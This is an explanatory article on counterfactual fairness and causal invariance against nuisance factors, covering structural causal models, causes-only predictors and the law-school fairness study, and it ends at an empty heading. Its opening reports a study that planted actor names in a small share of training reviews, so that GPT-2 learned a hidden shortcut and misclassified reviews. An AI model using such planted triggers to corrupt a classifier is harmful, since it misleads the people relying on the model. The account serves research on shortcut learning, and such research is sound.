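# Counterfactual fairness and causal invariance as defences against unmeasured nuisance factors in learned models

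## Causal models, counterfactuals and nuisance factors

Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual invariance are requirements on learned models, defined with tools from causal inference. Roughly, each requires a model's prediction for a case to stay the same if something about the case that should not matter were different. For example, if the only change to a film review is that one actor's name replaces another, a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative should give the same answer, but trained classifiers often fail to. The actor's name is a nuisance factor, meaning that it can influence the input but should not influence the prediction.

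Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, deliberately produced this failure. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted an actor's name into 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, using a "Good" actor only in positive reviews and a "Bad" actor only in negative ones. On test reviews with the original names, the model classified 84.09% of positive reviews and 69.91% of negative reviews correctly. Inserting the Bad actor into positive reviews cut accuracy on them to 54.30%, and inserting the Good actor into negative reviews cut it to 33.43%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When name and sentiment agreed, accuracy rose to 96.78% on positive reviews and 87.41% on negative ones, so learning the shortcut would have raised the model's score on a test set with the same pattern. With names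 in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that had the mismatched actor.

This can also happen when nobody has planted the names. In *Geometry matters*, Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found an IMDb review on which a convolutional network changed its label when they replaced "Kirsten Dunst" with any of several other actors. They picked this single review because the network was fragile on it, and they found that BERT, which has extensive pretraining, was less affected by such swaps. Pretraining is no guarantee, though, since GPT-2 is also extensively pretrained and still picked up the planted names. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) measured the effect of swapping names within a sentence more broadly, across four collections of text. The gap between the highest and lowest scores for a sentence averaged 0.36 to 0.42 for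 a sentiment model and a little more than 0.10 for a toxicity model.

### Structural causal models

To say what "the same review with a different actor" means, one needs a model of how the review came about. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved background term that stands for everything else. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write such a model as a triple (U, V, F). V contains the observable variables, U contains the background variables, which nothing in V causes, and F contains the functions, of the form

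V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i),

where pa_i are the direct causes, or parents, of V_i. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, add a fourth component, a probability distribution over U. With that in place the model generates data: draw the background terms at random, then compute each variable from its causes.

A causal graph represents the equations with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows forwards. The graphs in this literature normally contain no loops, so following arrows forwards from a variable never leads back to it.

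An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the equation for a variable A with the fixed value a and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the barometer on an espresso machine to show how intervening on a variable differs from observing it. A low reading normally goes with low pressure in the boiler, so someone who sees a reading of zero should expect the pressure to be low. But if someone breaks the barometer and forces the needle to zero, they should expect the pressure to stay the same, because the reading is an effect of the pressure and replacing the equation for an effect does not change its cause.

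A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had in the same case if another variable had been different. Computing one takes three steps, which the equation X = A + U can illustrate. Suppose that A = 1 and X = 3 in some case.

1. Infer the background term from what happened (the literature's name for this is abduction). Since 3 = 1 + U, U = 2.
2. Change the variable: replace the equation for A by A = 0.
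3. Recompute. With A = 0 and U = 2, X would have been 2.

The second line of that calculation is an ordinary intervention, but the whole calculation is a counterfactual because it keeps U = 2 from the actual case. If an experimenter set A = 0 for the whole population, X would equal U, and U would vary from case to case. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with images. Intervening on the background while specifying the main object may produce a very diverse collection of images with that object and that background. The counterfactual should be the original image with only its background altered.

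The evidence does not always determine the background term. Suppose X recorded only whether A + U exceeded 2. If a case with A = 1 passed the threshold, we would know only that U was above 1. Had A been 0, the case would have passed only if U were above 2, so the counterfactual answer is the probability that U exceeds 2 given that it exceeds 1. In general, the first step gives a distribution over U, and the last step turns it into a distribution over what would have happened.

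Recomputing can alter only the descendants of the changed variable, because every other variable gets the same inputs as before. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) write X(z) for the input that would have occurred if the nuisance factor Z had taken the value z, and they treat swapping a word in a text as a practical way to produce a pair of such inputs. The swap is an approximation. Replacing an actor's name in a review leaves the other sentences unchanged, but the reviewer might have written some of them differently if another actor had played the part.

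### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels by the kind of information needed to answer them.

Association concerns what one variable indicates about another, P(y | x). For example, sales records are enough to show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what follows from an action, P(y | do(x)), such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles its price. Sales records alone cannot show this, because earlier price rises came about under the market conditions of the time, and customers may react differently to this one. A randomised experiment could be used to estimate the effect, as could the records combined with a causal graph, provided the graph is right and the data include the relevant common causes. Counterfactuals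 concern what would have happened in cases whose outcomes are already known. P(y_x | x', y') is the probability that the outcome would have been y had the variable been x, given that the variable was in fact x' and the outcome was y'. A trial generally cannot be used to determine this because, as Pearl points out, nobody can re-run it on the patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. Answering counterfactual questions requires the structural equations, or at least some of their properties.

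Pearl's causal hierarchy is still the standard scheme. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates it in the potential-outcome language that statisticians favour. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses a third-level quantity that describes a group instead of a person: the distribution of outcomes that units given one treatment would have had under another.

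Moving from one level to the next almost always requires further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a measure-theoretic sense, data from one level leave some questions at the higher levels unanswered. The lowest step has no exceptions. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), the distribution of passively observed data never determines all the interventional distributions without assumptions about the model. The step from interventions to counterfactuals does have exceptions, such as a fully deterministic model, where the background terms do not vary and there is nothing to infer about the individual. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe the field as requiring assumptions beyond those of associational analysis.

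*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gap between the upper two levels with an example. Let a protected attribute A be 0 or 1, and let a prediction depend on A and on a background term U that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When U = 1 the prediction equals A, and when U = 0 it equals 1 − A. Half the population gets a prediction of 1 whether A is set to 0 or to 1 for everyone, so an experiment would find no effect of A. Yet each person's prediction would have been the opposite had their A been different. In a second model, the prediction equals U and doesn't depend on A for anyone. Both models have the same observational and interventional distributions, so as long as U is unobserved, no amount of data, experimental or otherwise, can distinguish them.

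Counterfactual fairness and counterfactual invariance both belong to the third level, since they compare predictions for one case under two values of A or Z, so they share this difficulty. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that some writers doubt whether such counterfactuals have any definite meaning. Loftus and colleagues concede that structural equations with unobserved terms are usually impossible to verify. They argue that people care about fairness to individuals, which distributions over groups cannot express, and that writing the equations down at least exposes the assumptions to criticism. That seems a reasonable defence of stating a requirement this way, but it does not help anyone check whether a given model meets it.

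### Where the misleading associations come from

Using a nuisance factor Z can improve a model's predictions on the training data only if Z helps to predict the label Y there. Z can help even when neither Z nor Y affects the other.

Confounding is an association produced by a common cause. Veitch and colleagues consider a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, where the nuisance factor is the review's sentiment. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book reviews may also collect more helpful votes. Sentiment and votes then go together across the site, even if a cheerful tone never earned anyone a vote. A small linear model, simplified from one in Loftus and colleagues, shows the size of the effect. Let C be the common cause, and let

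Z = C + E_Z and Y = C + E_Y,

where C and the two background terms E_Z and E_Y are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and a normal distribution. Half the variance of Z comes from C, so among cases with Z = z the average of C is z/2, and so is the average of Y. A model that predicts Y from Z will find that slope of one half and profit from it. Intervene to set Z to any value at all, and the average of Y stays at 0.

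Selection is an association produced by which cases enter the data. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Perhaps a horror film gets that many only if it is excellent, while most romantic comedies do regardless of quality. With invented numbers, suppose each genre has 100 films, 50 of them good. If all the romantic comedies pass the threshold but only the good horror films do, the data contain 50 horror films, all good, and 100 romantic comedies, half of them good. Genre then predicts quality in the sample but not among the original 200 films. It may be impossible to tell from the sample alone that selection created this association. Loftus and colleagues make the same point about police searches for drugs. If officers choose whom to stop partly by race, records of the stops alone are not enough to distinguish a real link between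 race and drug possession from one that the stopping policy created.

Both mechanisms are instances of d-separation, a general rule for reading independences off a causal graph. A path between two variables, whatever the direction of its arrows, carries association unless it is blocked. Holding fixed an intermediate variable (→ M →) or a common cause (← M →) blocks the path. A variable where two arrows meet (→ M ←), called a collider, blocks the path unless that variable or one of its descendants is held fixed. Two variables with no open path between them are independent in any data the model generates. In the film example, inclusion in the data is a collider between genre and quality, and anyone who works only with the included films is holding it fixed.

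### What it means for a nuisance to be unmeasured

A developer's options for handling a nuisance factor depend on how much is known about it. A labelled nuisance has a name and a recorded value for every training example, like the product category on a shopping site. An unlabelled nuisance has a name but no recorded values. For example, the developer of a review classifier may suspect that writing quality or tone is distorting the predictions but have no column in the data for either. An unspecified nuisance is one that nobody has named. "Unmeasured" covers both unlabelled and unspecified nuisances.

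Whether a nuisance factor is labelled, unlabelled or unspecified depends on what the model's developers know as well as on the factor itself. Eshuijs and colleagues knew which actor names they had planted and where, so for them the actor was a labelled nuisance. For a developer who had the same reviews but not that information, it would be unspecified. If that developer began to suspect actor names in general, the nuisance would become unlabelled, and software that finds names in text could then label it with fairly little effort. Tone is harder to label, but sometimes there is a proxy. Veitch and colleagues suggest using a review's star rating as a proxy for its sentiment. Neither approach works for a factor that nobody has thought of, and there may be many such factors. Veitch and colleagues call listing every latent aspect of a text that might matter "a herculean task".

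An unmeasured common cause is a different problem from an unmeasured nuisance factor, and either can occur without the other. In the book-review example, the nuisance is sentiment, which the star ratings record at least roughly. The common cause is whatever makes book reviewers cheerful and their readers generous with votes, and it can go unrecorded even when the nuisance is labelled. In the film example, the nuisance is unlabelled if the data set omits genre, but the association comes from the 100-review threshold, so there need not be a hidden common cause.

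The two gaps also do different damage. A hidden common cause gets in the way of estimating effects. Where C is the only common cause of X and Y and the data include it, one can compute the effect of X on Y from observations alone, by averaging over C:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) P(c).

Without measurements of C, nobody can evaluate the right-hand side, and more data of the same kind will not help. When a nuisance is unmeasured, the developer has no record of what the prediction should ignore, or does not even know what it is. An unmeasured common cause and an unmeasured nuisance can occur together. Kaddour and colleagues describe work by Singla and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which pictures of birds tend to include trees and boughs, and classifiers are more likely to mislabel the same object against a different background. Kaddour and colleagues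 treat the animal's environment as a hidden common cause. The boughs are the nuisance, and an annotator could have labelled them by tagging the background of every photograph, even if nobody recorded where the birds lived.

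## Why a predictor might use only the causes of the label

A developer who cannot list every nuisance factor could instead list what the prediction may depend on. One proposal is to use only the causal attributes, meaning the input features that help determine the true label. The model then ignores everything else, including factors nobody has thought of.

The argument for using only the causes of the label assumes that the mechanism producing the label from its causes stays the same across environments, while the label's other associations can change. An environment is a group of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital's records. If both assumptions are true, what a predictor has learned about how the label depends on its causes will still hold in a new environment, but a predictor that also relies on other features may make errors.

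*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) defends the stability of the mechanism by assuming that the distribution of an effect given its cause contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. The paper gives the example of RNA splicing, where the basic machinery may well be the same across species even though the genomes differ. A model of how a sequence determines its splicing could therefore carry over from one species to another. The paper also cautions that, with finite data, a model fitted mostly to common inputs may be wrong about inputs that were rare in training and are common later, even if P(Y | X) is the same everywhere.

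The other premise is easier to accept, because associations that come from confounding or selection depend on who is in the data and how they got there, and both vary. A deployed model can also change the associations it relies on. For example, if a lender's model gives higher scores to applicants with a habit that is only correlated with repaying loans, applicants can take up the habit without becoming more likely to repay. *Strategic classification* is the study of how people change their features in response to a model, and *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) examines what predictors based on causes offer in that setting.

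### A linear example

Let C be a cause of the label and S an effect of it, with

Y = C + E_Y and S = kY + E_S,

where C and the two noise terms are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that k = 1 in training. The best predictor from both features is (C + S)/2. Its error is (E_Y − E_S)/2, which has a mean square of 0.5. Predicting from C alone leaves the error E_Y, with a mean square of 1, so using S halves the error.

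Now suppose that k = −1 in a new environment. The error of (C + S)/2 becomes

C + 1.5E_Y − 0.5E_S,

and its mean square is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. That is worse than ignoring both features and always predicting 0, which gives 2. The predictor that uses C alone still has an error of 1, because the equation for Y is the same as before.

Changes smaller than a sign flip do less harm. For any k, the mean squared error of (C + S)/2 is (k² − 3k + 3)/2. This is below 1, the error of using C alone, whenever k lies between about 0.38 and 2.62, so the link between Y and S can weaken by more than half before dropping S would reduce the error. The error grows without limit as k moves further outside that range. If k varies between environments around an average of 1, the average error is (1 + v)/2, where v is the variance of k, so the predictor using C alone has a lower average error once v exceeds 1.

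*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for a model with the same structure, with least squares fitted to pooled data from several training environments. If k averages zero across environments, the predictor that uses only the causes has an expected error in a new environment no higher than the pooled predictor's. If the average isn't zero, the causes-only predictor is still better once k varies enough.

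### The minimax theorem

The main theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues concerns the worst case. Divide the features into a set C and the remainder N. The theorem assumes that

1. the distribution of Y given C is the same in every training environment, and
2. it is also the same in the test environment.

The linear version also assumes that Y is a linear function of C plus noise that is independent of C and has the same distribution everywhere. The nonlinear version drops this assumption.

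Let f_C(c) = E[Y | C = c] be the average label among cases with C = c. Consider every distribution in which Y given C is as it was in training, however strangely N behaves. According to the theorem, no continuous function of all the features has a smaller worst-case error over this family than f_C:

f_C ∈ argmin_f sup_P E_P[(Y − f(C, N))²].

The proof compares f_C with an arbitrary rival f. For any distribution Q in the family, it constructs a distribution P by drawing C and Y together as in Q and drawing N independently of both. P also belongs to the family, because Y given C has not changed and a technical condition on densities holds. Fixing N under P makes the rival a function of C alone without changing the distribution of C and Y. No function of C has a lower mean squared error than the conditional average f_C, so the rival's error under P is at least as large as f_C's. The error of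 f_C depends only on C and Y, so it is the same under P and Q, and the rival's error under P is at least as large as f_C's error under Q. Since this holds for every Q, the rival's worst-case error is at least as large as f_C's.

If Q is the training distribution with k = 1 in the linear example, the construction replaces S with an unrelated variable that has the same variance, 3. The error of (C + S)/2 then rises from 0.5 to 2, while the error of C alone stays at 1.

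Causes give a reason to expect that a suitable set C exists, although this proof does not use them. If the environments differ only by interventions on variables other than Y, then the equation for Y is the same in all of them, so the complete set of Y's direct causes satisfies both numbered assumptions. Only the assumption about the training environments can be tested on training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the test environment is strong and cannot be tested in advance, but they believe that no non-trivial guarantee is possible without something like it.

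The guarantee also depends on the family of environments being so large. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) notes that a predictor of this kind minimises the worst-case error but might not be the best one in the particular environment where it is used. With a different family, another predictor can have the smallest worst-case error. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that a predictor using all the stable information can have a larger worst-case error than one using only part of it.

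Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested the idea on yeast gene activity with real interventions. The data contained 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 in which experimenters had deleted one known gene. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of ten others in a held-out sample where one of the ten had been deleted. In 39 problems, the deleted gene was a cause of the target, and regression on all ten genes still worked. In another 269, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but did not cause it, and the same regression did poorly. On these 269 problems, a regression on genes whose relation to the target had been stable in training made fewer severe mistakes. On a second real data set, School, the method did no better or worse than pooling all the data, possibly because the environments differed too little.

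### Sixteen tasks in which the causes did worse

Deleting a gene is a very large intervention. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, studied more ordinary differences between groups of people and places. They used published research to decide which features caused each label in 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causes. They put obesity in a wider "arguably causal" group, since diabetes treatment can also lead to weight gain, and classed hypertension as an effect.

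In all 16 tasks, models using every available feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the original environment and the new one. In 7 tasks, models restricted to the causes did little more than predict the most common label. Five tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt regarded as effects of the label, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment every time. Models restricted to the causes had the smaller drop in accuracy only for hospital mortality, where the model was again predicting the most common label. A small drop alone does not show that a model is useful, because constant predictions are very stable.

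Nastl and Hardt do not think this contradicts the theory, and conclude that data of this kind are unlikely to satisfy its assumptions. One reason may be that the shifts were mild. In simulations for *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025), a regression that also used non-causes did better than one that used only causes when interventions were weak. As the interventions grew stronger, the first regression's worst-case error rose, while the second's performance stayed stable.

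In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. They found that many of the features Nastl and Hardt had classified as causes were the ones whose relation to the label changed most between environments, including place of birth and race in the income task. Many of the non-causes had a nearly constant relation to the label, so they gave a model reliable information. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the causal classifications were wrong or there were unmeasured common causes.

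That reply defends the theorem but makes the advice harder to follow. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research literature and a medical practitioner, and checked that misclassifying a single feature would not change their main result. If such a careful selection of causes still picks the least stable features, a developer with less time is unlikely to do better the same way. Researchers have also tried to find the causes by comparing several environments, using statistical tests instead of expert judgement.

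### When some causes are unobserved

The theorem requires the distribution of Y given C to be stable. The causal argument supports this for the complete set of Y's causes, but a data set rarely contains all of them. Let C now be the observed causes and H the hidden ones. In environment e,

P_e(Y | C) = Σ_h P(Y | C, h) P_e(h | C).

The first factor is the mechanism that produces Y, and it stays fixed. The second is the distribution of the hidden causes given the observed ones, which can differ between environments. So the relation between Y and its observed causes can shift even when the mechanism has not changed.

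Features that are not causes can then be useful as stand-ins for the hidden ones. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, work through an example with one hidden cause H, one observed cause C and a proxy W:

Y = H + C + E_Y and W = H − C + E_W,

where H, C and the noise terms are again independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding C to W gives H + E_W, a noisy reading of the hidden cause. Without any shift, the best prediction from C alone is C, with a mean squared error of 2, and the best prediction from both features is C + (W + C)/2, with an error of 1.5.

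If the environment changes and these two predictors stay fixed, either can have the lower error. When the mean of H rises by 2, the error of the predictor using only C rises to 6, while that of the predictor with the proxy rises to 2.5. Including the non-cause W makes the prediction more robust to this change because W moves with H and reflects part of the shift. If W instead becomes noisier, by an added variance w, the error with the proxy is 1.5 + w/4 and the error without it stays at 2, so dropping W is better once w exceeds 2.

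A method that requires invariance does badly here if the mean of H varies in training. No subset of C and W then has a stable relation to Y, so the method may predict the average label. Zuo and Wang show that this gives a higher error than predicting from C alone in every environment of their example.

### Choosing the features for each environment

Since the best set of features depends on the shift, Zuo and Wang propose choosing a new set in each environment. In the simpler version of their method, they fit one predictor for each candidate subset of features, using the pooled training data. For each training environment, they record each predictor's performance and a summary of the features, such as their standard deviations and correlations. They then fit a rule, for example a small decision tree, that uses the summary to choose the subset with the lowest expected error. Applying the rule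 in a new environment requires a batch of inputs but no labels.

In simulations of the example, some environments had a shifted mean for H and others had extra noise in C or W. Averaged over 60 test environments, the mean squared error was 3.38 using C alone, 2.29 using C and W throughout, and 2.11 with adaptive selection. Most of the improvement over C alone therefore came from keeping the proxy W. With few observations and very noisy training labels, the adaptive method did worse than always keeping W (3.96 against 3.34). If no training environment contained a shift, the method could not learn when to drop W, and its error was 2.42, the same as keeping W throughout.

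Zuo and Wang also used two real data sets. The first has 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather variables as features and each day as an environment. Adaptive selection had a mean squared error of 33.78, against 35.08 for least squares on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction, which searches for subsets of features with a stable relation to the label, found none, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.44. A "contextual" regression, in which every coefficient varied with the day's weather summary, had the lowest error, 30.37. On census records of income, with US states and other areas as the 51 environments, adaptive selection scored 0.6140 and least squares 0.6165, a difference well within the variation between test folds.

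The contextual regression is more flexible, but it has to extrapolate when a new environment is unlike the training ones. On the income data, its error rose to 1.1792 when a fixed summary replaced the learned one, mainly because of Alaska. Adaptive selection only chooses among or averages predictors fitted to all the data, and its error was 0.6152 under the same change.

Neither method can distinguish noise added to H from the same amount of noise added to W, because both have the same effect on the distribution of C and W. The predictor should keep W in the first case, because W becomes more informative about Y, but drop it in the second if there is enough noise. No rule that uses only unlabelled inputs can be right in both cases, so choosing correctly requires knowing which kind of shift is plausible. The evidence from this paper is therefore stronger against always excluding non-causes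 than for any particular way of choosing among them.

### When the mechanism itself changes

A predictor that uses every cause of the label can still fail in a new environment if those causes affect the label differently there. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved learning much more in Tennessee than in California. They regard such variation as normal in the social sciences, where there is less reason to expect a universal mechanism than in RNA splicing.

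In the earlier linear example, suppose the equation for the label changes from Y = C + E_Y to Y = −C + E_Y, while S = Y + E_S as in training. The predictor that uses only C then has a mean squared error of 5, whereas (C + S)/2 has an error of 1.5, because S still depends on Y in the same way. Using an effect therefore protects against changes in the mechanism that produces the label, but relying on causes is safer if the mechanism that produces the effect is more likely to change. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) similarly warns that strict invariance constraints are likely to be restrictive when interventions affect the response as well as the predictors.

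### When the label has no causes in the input

In many prediction tasks, the model predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of recognising a handwritten digit, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. This task is anti-causal because the label causes the input, and no part of the image causes the label. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that anti-causal classification problems seem to be more common in machine learning than causal ones. A classifier for such a problem would have no inputs left if it were restricted to the causes of the label.

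The stable mechanism in these tasks is P(X | Y), the process by which the label produces the input. What a classifier needs is

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X),

and this changes with the frequency of the labels. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with an illness and 10% of people without it. If half the patients at a clinic have the illness, a patient with the symptom has a 90% chance of being ill. If one patient in ten has it, the chance is 50%, although the illness produces the symptom exactly as before. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling P(X | Y) and combining it with the new label frequencies, which works if those are known.

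A nuisance factor complicates this remedy. If Z also influences the input, then

P(X | Y) = Σ_z P(X | Y, z) P(z | Y),

and the last factor changes whenever the association between Y and Z does. Veitch and colleagues consider predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review, with genre as the nuisance. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings to all films than fans of horror do, so words that reveal the genre help to predict the rating, and they will mislead the model on a site with a different audience. A rule of using only causes cannot separate these words from the reviewer's praise and complaints, since none of the text causes the rating. Veitch and colleagues instead state their requirement in terms of how the prediction responds to Z, which allows them to prove guarantees for anti-causal tasks too.

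## Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues had already stated a requirement of this kind for protected attributes such as race and sex. They call a predictor counterfactually fair if each person's prediction would have the same distribution had that person's protected attribute been different.

### The definition and the non-descendant lemma

Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded features, U the background terms of a structural causal model, and Ŷ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x and a,

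P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every value a' that A can take. The subscript A←a' stands for the intervention do(A = a'). The facts after the bar are the same on both sides and include the person's actual A. One therefore infers the background terms once, from the actual record, and then computes the prediction under each value of A. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, put it informally: given what we know about this person, we would not have predicted anything different had their protected attribute been different.

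A counterfactually fair predictor can give different predictions to people with equal features. In the earlier example, where X = A + U, the case with A = 1 and X = 3 had U = 2. Someone with A = 0 and the same X has U = 3. A predictor that returns U gives these two people different predictions, but it is counterfactually fair because the definition compares each person only with themselves under a different value of A, and changing A doesn't change their U.

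Counterfactual invariance is slightly stricter, since it requires the two predictions to be equal with probability one, whereas counterfactual fairness only requires equal distributions.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition comes from a lemma in the same paper: a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function of variables that are not descendants of A. To prove it, let W be any non-descendant of A. Both sides of the definition condition on the same record, so they use the same distribution for U. For any particular value u, the equations that lead to W never use A, so replacing the equation for A leaves W unchanged:

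W_{A←a}(u) = W_{A←a'}(u).

A function of such variables therefore has the same value in both calculations, whatever u is, and the two distributions are identical.

Background terms are never descendants of A, so the lemma covers any function of U. The converse is false, because a predictor that uses descendants of A can still be fair if the influences of A cancel out, though they generally do not.

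The lemma also permits some inputs that seem wrong. If race is protected but the mother's race is not, a predictor may use the mother's race, because a person's race does not cause their mother's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list of protected attributes is then at fault, and that it should normally include the causes of every attribute on it.

A perfectly accurate predictor can violate the definition. If some employers refuse to hire members of one group, and unemployment leads people to default on loans, then the protected attribute is a cause of default. A lender who predicted every default correctly would pass on the employers' discrimination. The definition forbids this, but a fair prediction does not prevent the defaults. According to the 2018 paper, the definition addresses the injustice only indirectly, in the hope that fairer lending will eventually change the causes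 of default.

### The red car

Deleting A from the inputs might seem like an obvious first step. Kusner and colleagues use the example of a car insurer to show that it can make a fair predictor unfair. The insurer wants to predict a driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars, but the insurer has no record of aggression, U. Members of one racial group also tend to drive red cars, although they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Let A stand for race and X for the colour of the car, as a number that is higher for redder cars. A simple version of the example is

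X = A + U and Y = 2U,

where A and U are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

A least-squares regression of Y on both X and A gives the prediction 2X − 2A, which equals 2U. This prediction is counterfactually fair because changing A would change X by the same amount, and the two changes cancel.

If the insurer deletes A, the slope on X is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 2/2 = 1,

so the prediction is X, or A + U, which is not fair. Suppose that A is 1 for the group that tends to drive red cars and −1 for an equally large group that does not. Drivers of average aggression have U = 0, and their accident rate is 0 on this scale whichever group they belong to. The regression on X alone predicts 1 for those in the first group and −1 for those in the second. Deleting the protected attribute created this dependence, because car colour now has to stand in for aggression and brings race with it. The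 deletion also costs accuracy. The error is now U − A, which has a mean square of 2, while the regression on both variables makes no error at all.

However, the fair formula may be hard to adopt. It charges two drivers with identical cars different premiums because of their race, and Loftus and colleagues note that the law sometimes prohibits treating similar people differently because of a protected attribute.

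Including A does not always help either. In another of the paper's examples, a city predicts arrests in order to allocate police. Segregated housing makes a resident's neighbourhood, X, depend on race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. Keep X = A + U and let

Y = 2U + X = 3U + A.

A regression on X and A reproduces this equation exactly, so its predictions depend on A. The best fair prediction is 3U, with a mean squared error of 1. But this error is measured against arrest records, which partly reflect where the police were looking, so some of the lost accuracy was in predicting police activity.

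### Three levels of assumption

In the red-car example, the insurer can calculate U as X − A, but only by knowing the equation for X. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of modelling assumption, from weakest to strongest:

1. Use only recorded features that are not descendants of A. This requires knowing which variables A affects and nothing more, but many data sets contain few such features or none.
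2. Add unrecorded background variables, such as a student's knowledge, as causes of the recorded features. Domain knowledge guides the choice of these variables, and the record of each person then gives a probability distribution over their values.
3. Specify the equations completely apart from an error term, for example V_i = f_i(pa_i) + e_i. One can then calculate each person's error terms by subtraction and use them as inputs, which extracts the most information from the record.

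Their training algorithm, FairLearning, takes a causal model and a data set of records (a, x, y). It works as follows.

1. For each person in the training data, draw m samples of U from its distribution given that person's x and a. Where no exact formula exists, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method approximates the draws.
2. Replace the person's record with m copies, each containing one of the sampled values.
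3. Fit a predictor g to the enlarged data by minimising the ordinary prediction error for Y. Allow g to use only U and the recorded non-descendants of A.
4. For a new person, infer the distribution of U from their x and a, and report the average of g over it.

The protected attribute is thus used only to infer U. The label is not used to infer an individual's U, because it will not be available when the model makes real predictions.

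Averaging over U in the last step can make the prediction depend on A again when the record does not determine U. Suppose that U is normal and the insurer's only information about U is whether the car is red, meaning whether A + U is above 0. A driver with A = 1 and U = 0.5 has a red car, so the insurer infers that U is above −1 and reports 0.58, the average of 2U given that information. Had A been −1, the same driver's car would not have been red, and the insurer would have inferred that U was below 1 and reported −0.58. The reported average is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though the function 2U is. This problem does not arise at the third level, where the record determines the error terms exactly.

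All of this depends on the causal model, which Kusner and colleagues recommend treating as provisional. They point to their own method for enforcing approximate fairness under several competing models at once when experts disagree about which is right.

### The law-school study

Kusner and colleagues illustrated the method with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their entrance-exam score (LSAT), earlier grade-point average (GPA), race and sex. They believed that race and sex influence both LSAT and GPA, so a first-level predictor had no recorded feature to use.

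For the second level, they assumed that an unrecorded variable, knowledge, affects the LSAT score, the GPA and the first-year grade, and is independent of race and sex. They inferred each student's knowledge and predicted the grade from it. For the third level, they first predicted the LSAT score and the GPA from race and sex alone. They then predicted the grade from the residuals, meaning how far each student's scores were above or below those predictions.

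| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair, second level | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, third level | residuals of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |

The two fair predictors' errors were about 5% and 6% higher than the full model's. As expected, the predictor with stronger assumptions was the more accurate of the two.

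To check fairness, the researchers fitted their second-level model to the data, used it to generate students' records with their actual race or sex and with a different one, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and shifted the unaware model's somewhat less, so deleting race helped here, unlike in the red-car example. In the law-school model, race directly affects the grade as well as the test scores, and a predictor given race can use that link. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions because the fitted links from sex to the two scores were weak.

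This check assumes that Kusner and colleagues' causal model is true. If knowledge is not independent of race, perhaps because schooling differs, or if the exam and the grades measure different abilities, the comparison provides little information about real students. Kusner and colleagues anticipate this criticism and answer that researchers normally assess causal methods on simulations that satisfy the assumptions, and that validating a causal model is a separate task with its own literature. This is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but the study is still evidence only about the loss of accuracy, not about whether either predictor is fair.

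### Path-specific fairness

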